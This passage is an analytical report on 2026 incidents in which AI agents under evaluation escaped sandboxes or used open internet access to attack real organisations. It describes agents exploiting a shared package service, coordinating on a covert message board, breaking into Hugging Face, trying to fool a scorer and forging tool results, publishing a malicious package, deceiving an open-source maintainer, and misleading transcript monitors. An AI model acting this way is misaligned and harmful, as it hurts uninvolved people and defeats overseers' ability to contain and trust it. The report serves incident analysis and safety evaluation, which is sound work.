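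The scoring also needs work. Ho calculates risk management as 1/(1 + *L*), where *L* is a weighted total of harmful events, so a run without any should score 1. Runs with no listed violations scored 0.69, which implies that something else raised *L* to 0.45. The four models are also well behind the strongest models of December 2026, so the method is more useful than the scores.

### Models that suspect a test

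Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is checking, 3.1% would be too low an estimate for real work.

Suspicion of a test can also raise the rate of harmful behavior. In the simulated capture-the-flag task, Anthropic found that the model had said it believed the situation was fake in some way in every run with severe harm. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. A model that believes nobody can be hurt may attack more freely than it would in a real company's network. So even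 when evaluators know that a model suspected a test, they don't know whether to adjust the result up or down.

A model's stated beliefs may not explain its actions either. When Anthropic edited the record of Mythos 5's real incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's claim that it was in a simulation may have been partly an excuse. If so, a perfectly realistic test wouldn't remove the behaviour, and discarding runs in which a model says it suspects a simulation would lose some of the most important evidence.

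More realism would still help, because a model in a simulation is correct to suspect it, and the suspicion is sometimes easy to justify. Anthropic concedes that the messages its auditor writes while posing as a human can read as machine-written. But the most realistic test uses live systems, where an agent that fails can harm real people. Replaying a record with one detail changed, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7, is a good compromise. As long as its tools are simulated, the replay puts no one at risk, and it can show whether signs that a situation is real affect a model's choices.

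Containment tests mostly avoid this problem, since an operating system allows or refuses a deletion whatever the agent believes. But an agent asked to break out of a sandbox might suspect a test and hold back, making a weak sandbox look strong. Fixed commands like Jing's largely remove that risk, but they test only the attacks someone thought to write down.

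## The OpenAI incident and the controls behind the sandbox

OpenAI's incident of July 2026 is the best-documented case of what happens to other safeguards after a real boundary fails. Agents working on ExploitGym, the set of exploit-writing tasks, escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Several downstream controls should have stopped them or limited the damage, but most relied on the same shared software.

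That software was an internal copy of a package service called Artifactory, from which sandboxed agents installed their tools. OpenAI used it so that sandboxes wouldn't have to contact public package registries, which is a common and sensible precaution. But many runs shared the service, and it could reach the internet.

Both companies have published accounts. Hugging Face published the first, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before anyone had identified the intruder. It later added a technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI released its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

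### Ten weeks from the first note to disclosure

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run can't finish its task without the internet and tries to reach it through the package service. The attempt fails but leaves a file there. |
| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a note in the service asking for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and add their own, which creates a message board. |
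| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around the same time, an OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym evaluation and let the evaluation continue. |
| 4–6 July | The service breaks down under the agents' traffic. OpenAI discovers the compromise and rebuilds the service. |
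| 7 July | Cyber evaluations restart. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service and start a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posts them on the board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop its ExploitGym runs. |
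| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident. |

OpenAI's log of key events also lists an earlier file, which agents wrote to the service on 20 April, but gives no purpose for it.

OpenAI reports that once the agents were inside Hugging Face, they went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's timeline, as Schneier quotes it, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or more than 160 an hour. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected to the evaluation.

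Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort through security signals. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used an open-weight model, which they could run on their own machines.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in.

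### Network denial

OpenAI's outbound network controls worked as a second layer of defense after the first boundary failed. On 9 July, an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. It then tried to connect to the internet, but the controls blocked the connection.

But the controls had to let traffic through to the package service so the agents could install packages. The agent exploited flaws in the service and reached the internet through it. The network controls still blocked the direct route, but they depended on the package service to block the indirect one.

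A reachability graph like the one described earlier would have shown this path, and OpenAI had already seen agents use it. The route that opened on 26 May ran through the same service but used a different flaw.

### Separation between runs

OpenAI gave each run its own container and intended the agents to work alone, but the package service kept what one run wrote and showed it to the others. The first message board required no security flaw, because agents used the shared credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages. After the rebuild, OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads and restricted the requests agents could make. The agents found another way to leave messages, again using only the permissions they needed to install packages. Wijk and colleagues point out that the package service isn't explicitly designed to keep its users apart.

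Keeping the runs separate therefore depended entirely on a service that didn't separate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and within the day more than 90% of the agents on the board had joined in.

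The board also let agents run experiments that a lone agent would have had no reason to try. Some agents with little working time left gave up their own tasks to test something for the others. One agent's test ended its run, and the others warned each other not to repeat it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a very long time.

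An evaluator who estimates risk one run at a time would miss the effect of a shared board. Once one agent finds a way out, every agent on the board can use it, whereas agents in separate runs each have to find their own.

### Credential limits

Two things went wrong with credentials: OpenAI chose to give many workloads the same one, and on 26 June a flaw in the package service let agents turn that ordinary credential into administrator rights.

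Removing the shared credential in early July was the right fix for the first problem, but it couldn't fully solve the second because the service still issued and checked its own credentials. On 13 July agents took over the rebuilt service and obtained the key it used to sign administrator credentials, so they could make new ones. On 19 July agents running on a different model, in a separate evaluation, found key material that earlier agents had left in the service and made themselves administrators again. Cancelling individual credentials would not have kept them out for long. By this point, credential limits and run separation both depended on the package service being secure.

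Credentials mattered just as much outside OpenAI. The agents started with passwords and tokens that people had accidentally published, then collected ones that gave them more access from the Hugging Face machines they entered. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run code.

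Narrow permissions limited one agent's access. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models involved, took temporary credentials from a Hugging Face server. The credentials let it read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to read the wider cluster's secrets. Other agents found broader credentials and got much further.

### Integrity of shared software

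The package service also supplied the software images that OpenAI's practice targets ran from. From 9 July, agents managed to store their own image under a trusted image's name. If OpenAI's systems had then started or restarted a target that used that name, they could have automatically run the agents' image.

OpenAI found no evidence that any workload did so. Wijk and colleagues describe agents working for days on ways to make a target reload, without success in the period they studied. The control still failed, because it relied on the package service to match names with contents. The failure had no effect because no target happened to reload, and an operator can't rely on that. An independent safeguard would have been to sign images with a key held elsewhere and have each target's host check the signature before running an image.

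### Alerts and the decision to stop

The monitoring tool didn't run on the package service, but on 27 June it detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

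The control worked, but staff didn't act on the alert. Agents had gained administrator rights the day before and kept them for another week. The activity ended only because the service broke down under the load. OpenAI doesn't explain the staff's reasoning. Scanning is normal behaviour for an agent told to break into software, so staff may have read the alert as a sign that the test was going more or less as planned.

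OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although a team had seen activity on it in May and the responders had described it on 27 June. The leaders approved repairs without that knowledge, and evaluations restarted on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats the May sighting and the June alert as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

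OpenAI left the service as it was in May, which may have helped to train the model that exploited it in July. OpenAI trained the research model that led the intrusion while the first message board and the first internet route were open. Later reviews of one training run that contributed to the model found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and shared information they shouldn't have. Some of this behaviour earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur.

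Monitoring alone failed from 8 to 13 July, when no alert led OpenAI to the ongoing attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company learned of the breach a week after it happened. OpenAI says that the monitor it has since deployed, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the claim.

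The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led responders to stop the ExploitGym runs, but they only began doing so at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of a machine underneath the package service and read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so the alerts might not have stayed independent of the agents for much longer.

The event that did most to curb the attack may have been an accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process killed the runs. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

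### The arithmetic of dependence

Suppose an evaluator has three controls, and each fails to stop an agent once in 100 trials. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same trial is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. But if all three rest on one service, and that service fails once in 100 trials, they all fail together once in 100. The second arrangement is 10,000 times as likely to let an agent through, although a list of its controls would look the same.

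Most real systems fall somewhere between the two. Let *c* be the chance that the shared service fails and takes every control with it, and let *p* be the chance that each control fails for its own reasons. Then

P(all three fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*³

If *p* is 1 in 100 and *c* is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is almost exactly 1 in 1,000, and the shared service accounts for about 99.9% of it. Adding a fourth control that depended on the same service would barely reduce the total, while halving *c* would nearly halve it.

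The chance of at least one complete failure also rises with the number of runs. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in early July. The table shows this chance for 10,000 runs, assuming the runs don't affect one another.

| Arrangement | Chance in one run | Chance in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent controls | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1% |
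| Three controls with a shared service that fails once in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | More than 99.99% |
| Three controls that rest entirely on a service that fails once in 100 | 1 in 100 | Practically certain |

These numbers illustrate the structure and don't estimate OpenAI's actual risk. Assuming random failure is also generous, because an agent that searches for flaws can exploit one repeatedly after finding it, and OpenAI's agents told each other what they found. The package service had more than one flaw. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to release notes from its maker, JFrog, that list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

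In OpenAI's case, network denial, run separation, credential limits and software integrity all leaned on the package service. Counting them as four layers would have been a mistake. Alerts were a separate layer, but an alert protects nothing until someone responds, so the two chances multiply in the other direction:

P(stop) = P(alert) × P(someone stops the run | alert)

If a monitor detects 99% of incidents and staff stop the run in half of those cases, they stop slightly under half of all incidents. Improving the monitor further would raise that share by at most half a percentage point, so it would be much better to decide in advance which alerts require a stop.

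OpenAI now recommends several overlapping but independent controls across prevention, detection and mitigation. Designers can check that controls are independent by listing every service, key and machine that has to work correctly for each one to hold. If two controls share an item, designers shouldn't multiply the two failure rates to estimate the chance that both controls fail.

### Tasks that no model had solved

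OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Participation also rose with reasoning effort, meaning how much a model may write to itself while it works on a problem. OpenAI gave some agents a far larger allowance than its customers get. The effects of difficulty and effort are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task can use its whole allowance and so has longer to find the board than one that finishes an easy task.

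The agents' written reasoning is better evidence that impossible tasks were a cause. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The agent that started the main July board had concluded that its task couldn't be solved as intended, and it asked for ideas in its first message.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, but only 198 remain unsolved by any model. Either the estimate is too high, or models have received credit for some tasks through unintended routes.

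The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal the solutions, and OpenAI gives much the same motive. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of starting the board, the agents could generate the right answer to any task. The agents expected an automated scorer to also read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained by cheating. They spent most of their later effort trying to fool that check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

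OpenAI wasn't running such a check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and passed.

Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. A language model classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. Their account is still more convincing than Hugging Face's on this point, because they could read the agents' reasoning.

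Moving the solutions out of reach would have left the more common motive in place. A safe exit like the one Raftari proposes might address both motives, if training also rewarded the model for using it.

### A persistent model and a trusted service

Experts quickly disagreed about what had gone wrong. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, who denied that the agent had gone rogue. He thought it had done what OpenAI asked, but by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

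The later evidence favours Hobbhahn. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified flaw in its target. The agents understood this mandate and often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one agent refused to take part, and another avoided an action that could have deleted Hugging Face's machines, but such hesitation rarely changed what agents did.

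Other experts blamed the infrastructure. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that this kind of testing was normal and that OpenAI should probably have isolated its test environment. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the agent did not appear to be well sandboxed or monitored. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the main lessons are to isolate whatever executes code and to monitor credentials, and both lessons predate the incident.

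The infrastructure explanation better accounts for the July break-in. The same model with the same intentions would probably not have reached Hugging Face if the package service had held a fixed set of packages with no internet connection. The network controls had just blocked a determined agent, and OpenAI had known for weeks that agents were misusing the package service.

The model's persistence explains why a partial repair failed. OpenAI blocked the flaw it had found, but agents were back on the internet within hours of the restart. An operator can't patch flaws that nobody has discovered. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. That seems right, especially since OpenAI's later tests suggest that a different harness and prompt can greatly reduce how often agents exceed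 their limits.

The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which model's agents were more likely to join without knowing how many of each the company started.

### Reports written by participants

The admissions in OpenAI's report are the easiest part to believe, because the company had no obvious reason to invent the decision of 27 June, the May sighting or the theft of 956 secrets. Outsiders can also confirm some events. In its own investigation, Hugging Face found OpenAI's hostname and the outside storage account that OpenAI's agents had used, and JFrog acknowledged the flaws in its product.

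Statements that something did not happen are weaker than statements that it did. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the modified software image, but agents had administrator rights over the service that held the image. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained those rights, and Wijk and colleagues examined that copy. They think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way but can't rule it out.

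The records of individual runs raise a similar problem. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had made a tool return a false result, though the two statements may concern different logs. All of these false results were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to find.

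Forlini points out that OpenAI hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders can't check whether the network limits appeared as instructions, as claims or not at all, a difference Anthropic considers important.

The outside investigation fills only some of these gaps. OpenAI set the investigation's dates and could remove non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. That model had taken part in the incident, and its descriptions of the agents' conduct were sometimes too charitable.

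The investigation also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security compromise. Independent evidence is fairly good on the agents' behavior and goals, and Hugging Face's logs are good evidence of what the agents did after they reached its systems. But almost all the evidence about which of OpenAI's controls failed, and why, comes from OpenAI itself. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and the subpoena may eventually produce records that OpenAI didn't select.

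## Incidents in tests that had live internet access

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a package service to reach the internet. In several other tests in 2026, agents attacked real companies and people through internet connections that were already open. Irregular, an outside company that runs cyber evaluations for AI developers, built tests for Anthropic and Google in which the connection was open by mistake. AISI intentionally allowed internet access in its own tests.

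| Tests | Date of incidents | Internet access | Limits stated to the agents | How the operator found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in Irregular's environments | January 2026 onwards | Open by mistake | "No internet access", but no list of permitted systems | Anthropic searched old transcripts |
| Google's Gemini in Irregular's environment | May 2026 | Open by mistake | Unknown | Irregular told Google in late July |
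| AISI's cyber ranges | 25–28 July 2026 | Deliberate | No ban on using the internet or deceiving people | Security alert on 28 July |
| Anthropic's other evaluations and internal use | Various, including 18 July 2026 | Deliberate | Varied by task | Anthropic widened its search |

### Models that were told they were offline

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The company started searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which models entered the systems of three organisations. The models needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

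All six runs were capture-the-flag tasks with the usual cyber safeguards off. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular. The false statement gave the models a reason to think any real system they found was simulated. This helps explain why Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions.

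In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. The table shows how each model came to attack outsiders and what ended the attack.

| Model | Why it looked beyond its target | Response to signs that the systems were real | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target and couldn't abort the task | Treated them as part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |
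| Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the fictional one | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it had permission | The company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise mentioned a software package that didn't exist | Explained the signs away | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Decided that the internet was a replica, then recognised a real company | The model stopped |

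Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in all four of its runs. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. Anthropic later questioned the model at points in the record of that run. 89% of the time it said the company was real, and 75% of the time it said it had authorisation. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, the model admitted every time that it had no authorisation. In replays of the key moments, it raised the issue of permission on its own only 1.5% of the time.

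Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Opening an account took hundreds of actions, during which the model looked for a phone number and for money to pay for one. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms checking new packages for malware. One firm's system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then decided that the internet was simulated.

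Anthropic tested whether that conclusion was reasonable by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. They judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the actual run, the model clearly did so in its reasoning only three times, about 1% of the time. Part of this gap may arise because the fresh copies didn't see the earlier context, which included the prompt's claim that the environment was simulated. The replays mentioned earlier, in which Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, are harder to explain this way. When the model was about to commit to its plan, that evidence raised the share of replays in which it said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence.

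Reminders worked better, but their effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder was three turns old. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a limit stated once at the start of the prompt may have little effect by the time it matters.

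### A stop that may have been luck

The research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens, or fragments of words, trying to work out whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica and broke into a neighbouring machine. It then recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack. Its decision to stop looked encouraging in July, when Anthropic wrote that more advanced models might respond more appropriately.

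When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, for up to ten actions at a time, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. Suppose each further stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping. The chance that it stopped at some point within *n* stretches would then be

P(stops) = 1 − 0.945*ⁿ*

or about 43% within 100 actions and 94% within 500. But if a model that carries on once tends to keep carrying on, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Even on the first assumption, a company would often have to endure hundreds of further actions.

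The same model quit much more often when it had a proper way to do so. Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task with a command, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. In replays that started when the model found its target gone, it quit every time within four turns. In replays that started later, when it was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. This is some of the best evidence available for the safe exits that Raftari proposes, and it suggests offering them early, before an agent has settled on an alternative.

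Agents also need a working way to abort a task. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort because its task had become impossible, but a mistake in Anthropic's harness made the command fail. It tried seven more times. Between attempts, it broke into an outsider's machine, collected credentials and read one person's private information.

### The search that missed an incident

Anthropic's first review, which relied on AI agents to search the records quickly, missed that run. Anthropic says the search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently.

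Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the search. A method that missed a third of incidents would still find all four about one time in five, since (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20. Anthropic also designed the search after learning about these cases, so the search may be better at finding similar incidents than unfamiliar ones.

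A model that reviews transcripts can also be misled by the agent's own excuses. In a test, a monitor that Anthropic uses to review its agents' work after the fact flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The agent had repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. With those statements removed, the monitor flagged about half. But removing an agent's reasoning can also hide evidence. The same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if the model hadn't written about the harm it caused. A careful review would probably need to read each transcript both with and without the agent's reasoning.

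Anthropic could not have relied on the victims to detect the intrusions in place of this review. When it published its first account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### Gemini and the three companies

Google's case is known mainly from statements to the press. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed three intrusions by Gemini during Irregular's tests in May. Again, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. In one intrusion, Gemini guessed passwords until one worked. In the other two, it used the published credentials mentioned earlier. Irregular said the model wasn't supposed to have internet access.

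According to Google, Gemini stopped as soon as it realised that the companies were real, but in each case it had already gained access. An agent that checks who owns a system only after breaking in checks too late to protect the owner. The replays of Anthropic's research model are another reason not to infer too much from the stops. Gemini may reliably stop at that point, or it may have stopped three times and carried on in other runs that nobody has described.

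Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google decided not to publicise the intrusions because they caused no damage, and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty. The comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties invite outside researchers to find and report security flaws, and usually say what is in scope, whereas these companies had agreed to nothing. Google also learned of the intrusions from Irregular in late July, about two months after they happened, so the companies could hardly have received a prompt report. Google has since informed the companies and federal authorities, but hasn't said which version of Gemini was involved.

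An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the security issues behind Gemini's intrusions had also led to the incidents with other developers' models, and that Irregular had fixed all known issues on its side. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run. Several developers depended on one evaluator's environment, much as OpenAI's controls depended on one package service, and a single misunderstanding exposed more than one of them.

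### AISI's deliberate connection

Between 25 and 28 July, a few days after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges to compare the ranges. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it. Cyber safeguards were off. In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run.

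In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent files and messages to real people, and planted instructions where it thought other people's AI coding tools might follow them.

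One agent left messages on a public website for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. OpenAI's agents had coordinated through a service inside the company's network, but these agents used a public website, so separating the runs' containers from one another could not prevent the coordination.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July because data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's network, so an agent that sent all its traffic directly to GitHub might not have triggered it.

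AISI hadn't told the agents to use the internet only for tools, or to avoid deceiving people. AISI says it hadn't thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. This false premise differed from Anthropic's but pushed agents toward the same kind of behavior. It doesn't fully explain that behavior, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

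None of the agents tried to break out of the virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI found no harm from the incidents, but it admits that in several cases success or failure depended on whether a person was paying attention. It also acknowledges accepting the risk of internet access for earlier models and not revisiting that decision quickly enough as models improved.

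### Ordinary tasks on live websites

The incidents described so far all came from tests in which an agent's job was to hack something. In October, Anthropic also reported unintended actions on real websites in a wider range of evaluations and in its own internal work. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* lists several. Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to run commands and finish its calculations. Mythos 5 obtained public records without paying the required fee. A research model submitted a real government form.

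In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. According to the police, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, almost three weeks after publishing the results of its 481-million-transcript search. Those results ruled out only further incidents of similar or greater severity, so the tip doesn't contradict them, but it shows how much a search can leave out when it looks only for incidents as serious as a break-in.

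Clearer instructions might not have been enough here. In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 understood its instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An enforcement point that blocked submissions would have prevented this regardless of what the model expected.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and describes most of them as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. They still weaken Anthropic's September statement that the behaviour in its cyber incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything. Breaking into a university server to finish a calculation looks like a milder form of the same behaviour, in a task that didn't call for hacking.

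Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* adds that the company moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others. In Anthropic's tests, its new detection tools blocked every reported case, but this shows only that the tools can catch behaviour the company already knows about.

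### Operational failure or alignment failure?

Anthropic first described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, the models did what a capture-the-flag exercise requires, and the fault lay in an open connection and a false statement. A month later, Anthropic still described an operational failure but added two alignment failures: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, it added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

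Google has taken a position close to Anthropic's first one. It doesn't regard Gemini's behaviour as misalignment, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Some outside commentators also emphasise the set-up. TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* argues that only a naming convention separated simulated targets from real ones, with no access control to enforce it. The security company Sophos makes the related point that authorising a model to attack one target doesn't limit where else it goes.

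The operational explanation has a good deal of support. None of the Irregular incidents could have happened on a closed network. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit but couldn't, and Opus 4.7 left the real company alone in replays where an operator's note prohibited access. These models might well have caused no harm in a properly built test.

A purely operational explanation fits Mythos 5 much less well. Better evidence that the internet was real made no clear difference to how often the model went ahead, and it reliably left real systems alone only when it was told plainly in a message that they were live. AISI's test is also hard to explain this way. AISI deliberately provided the internet connection and doesn't report telling its agents that they were offline. Yet in that test, which another organisation had designed, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real maintainer.

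The evidence is weak on whether Mythos 5 privately knew that its environment was real. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's output described the environment as real. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this, because a model with an open connection is equally dangerous whether it has convinced itself that the environment is simulated or is only pretending to believe it.

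Operational failures probably explain how the agents reached strangers' systems, and alignment failures probably explain much of what some of them did there. The balance differs by model. Opus 4.7 was mostly mistaken about what it was permitted to do, while Mythos 5 largely disregarded signs that its targets were real. Anthropic's revised account deserves more weight than its first because it rests on six weeks of experiments and moved some of the blame from an environment that Irregular had built to models that Anthropic had trained. Google's view may be right for Gemini, but it resembles a conclusion that Anthropic dropped after looking more closely.

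### Realism and risk

There are good reasons to give agents internet access during tests. Criminals have it, so an offline test may underestimate what they could do with a model. Internet access can also reveal behaviour that an offline range with no people in it couldn't, such as an agent's willingness to invent false identities and pressure a stranger. AISI said that it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

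But people outside the test bore the risk of that discovery without having agreed to it. The maintainer on GitHub became part of a government experiment without knowing it. Live access also doesn't always improve the measurement. In the Irregular tests, the flags weren't on the outside systems, so the hours models spent attacking those systems gave little information about whether the models could solve the intended task.

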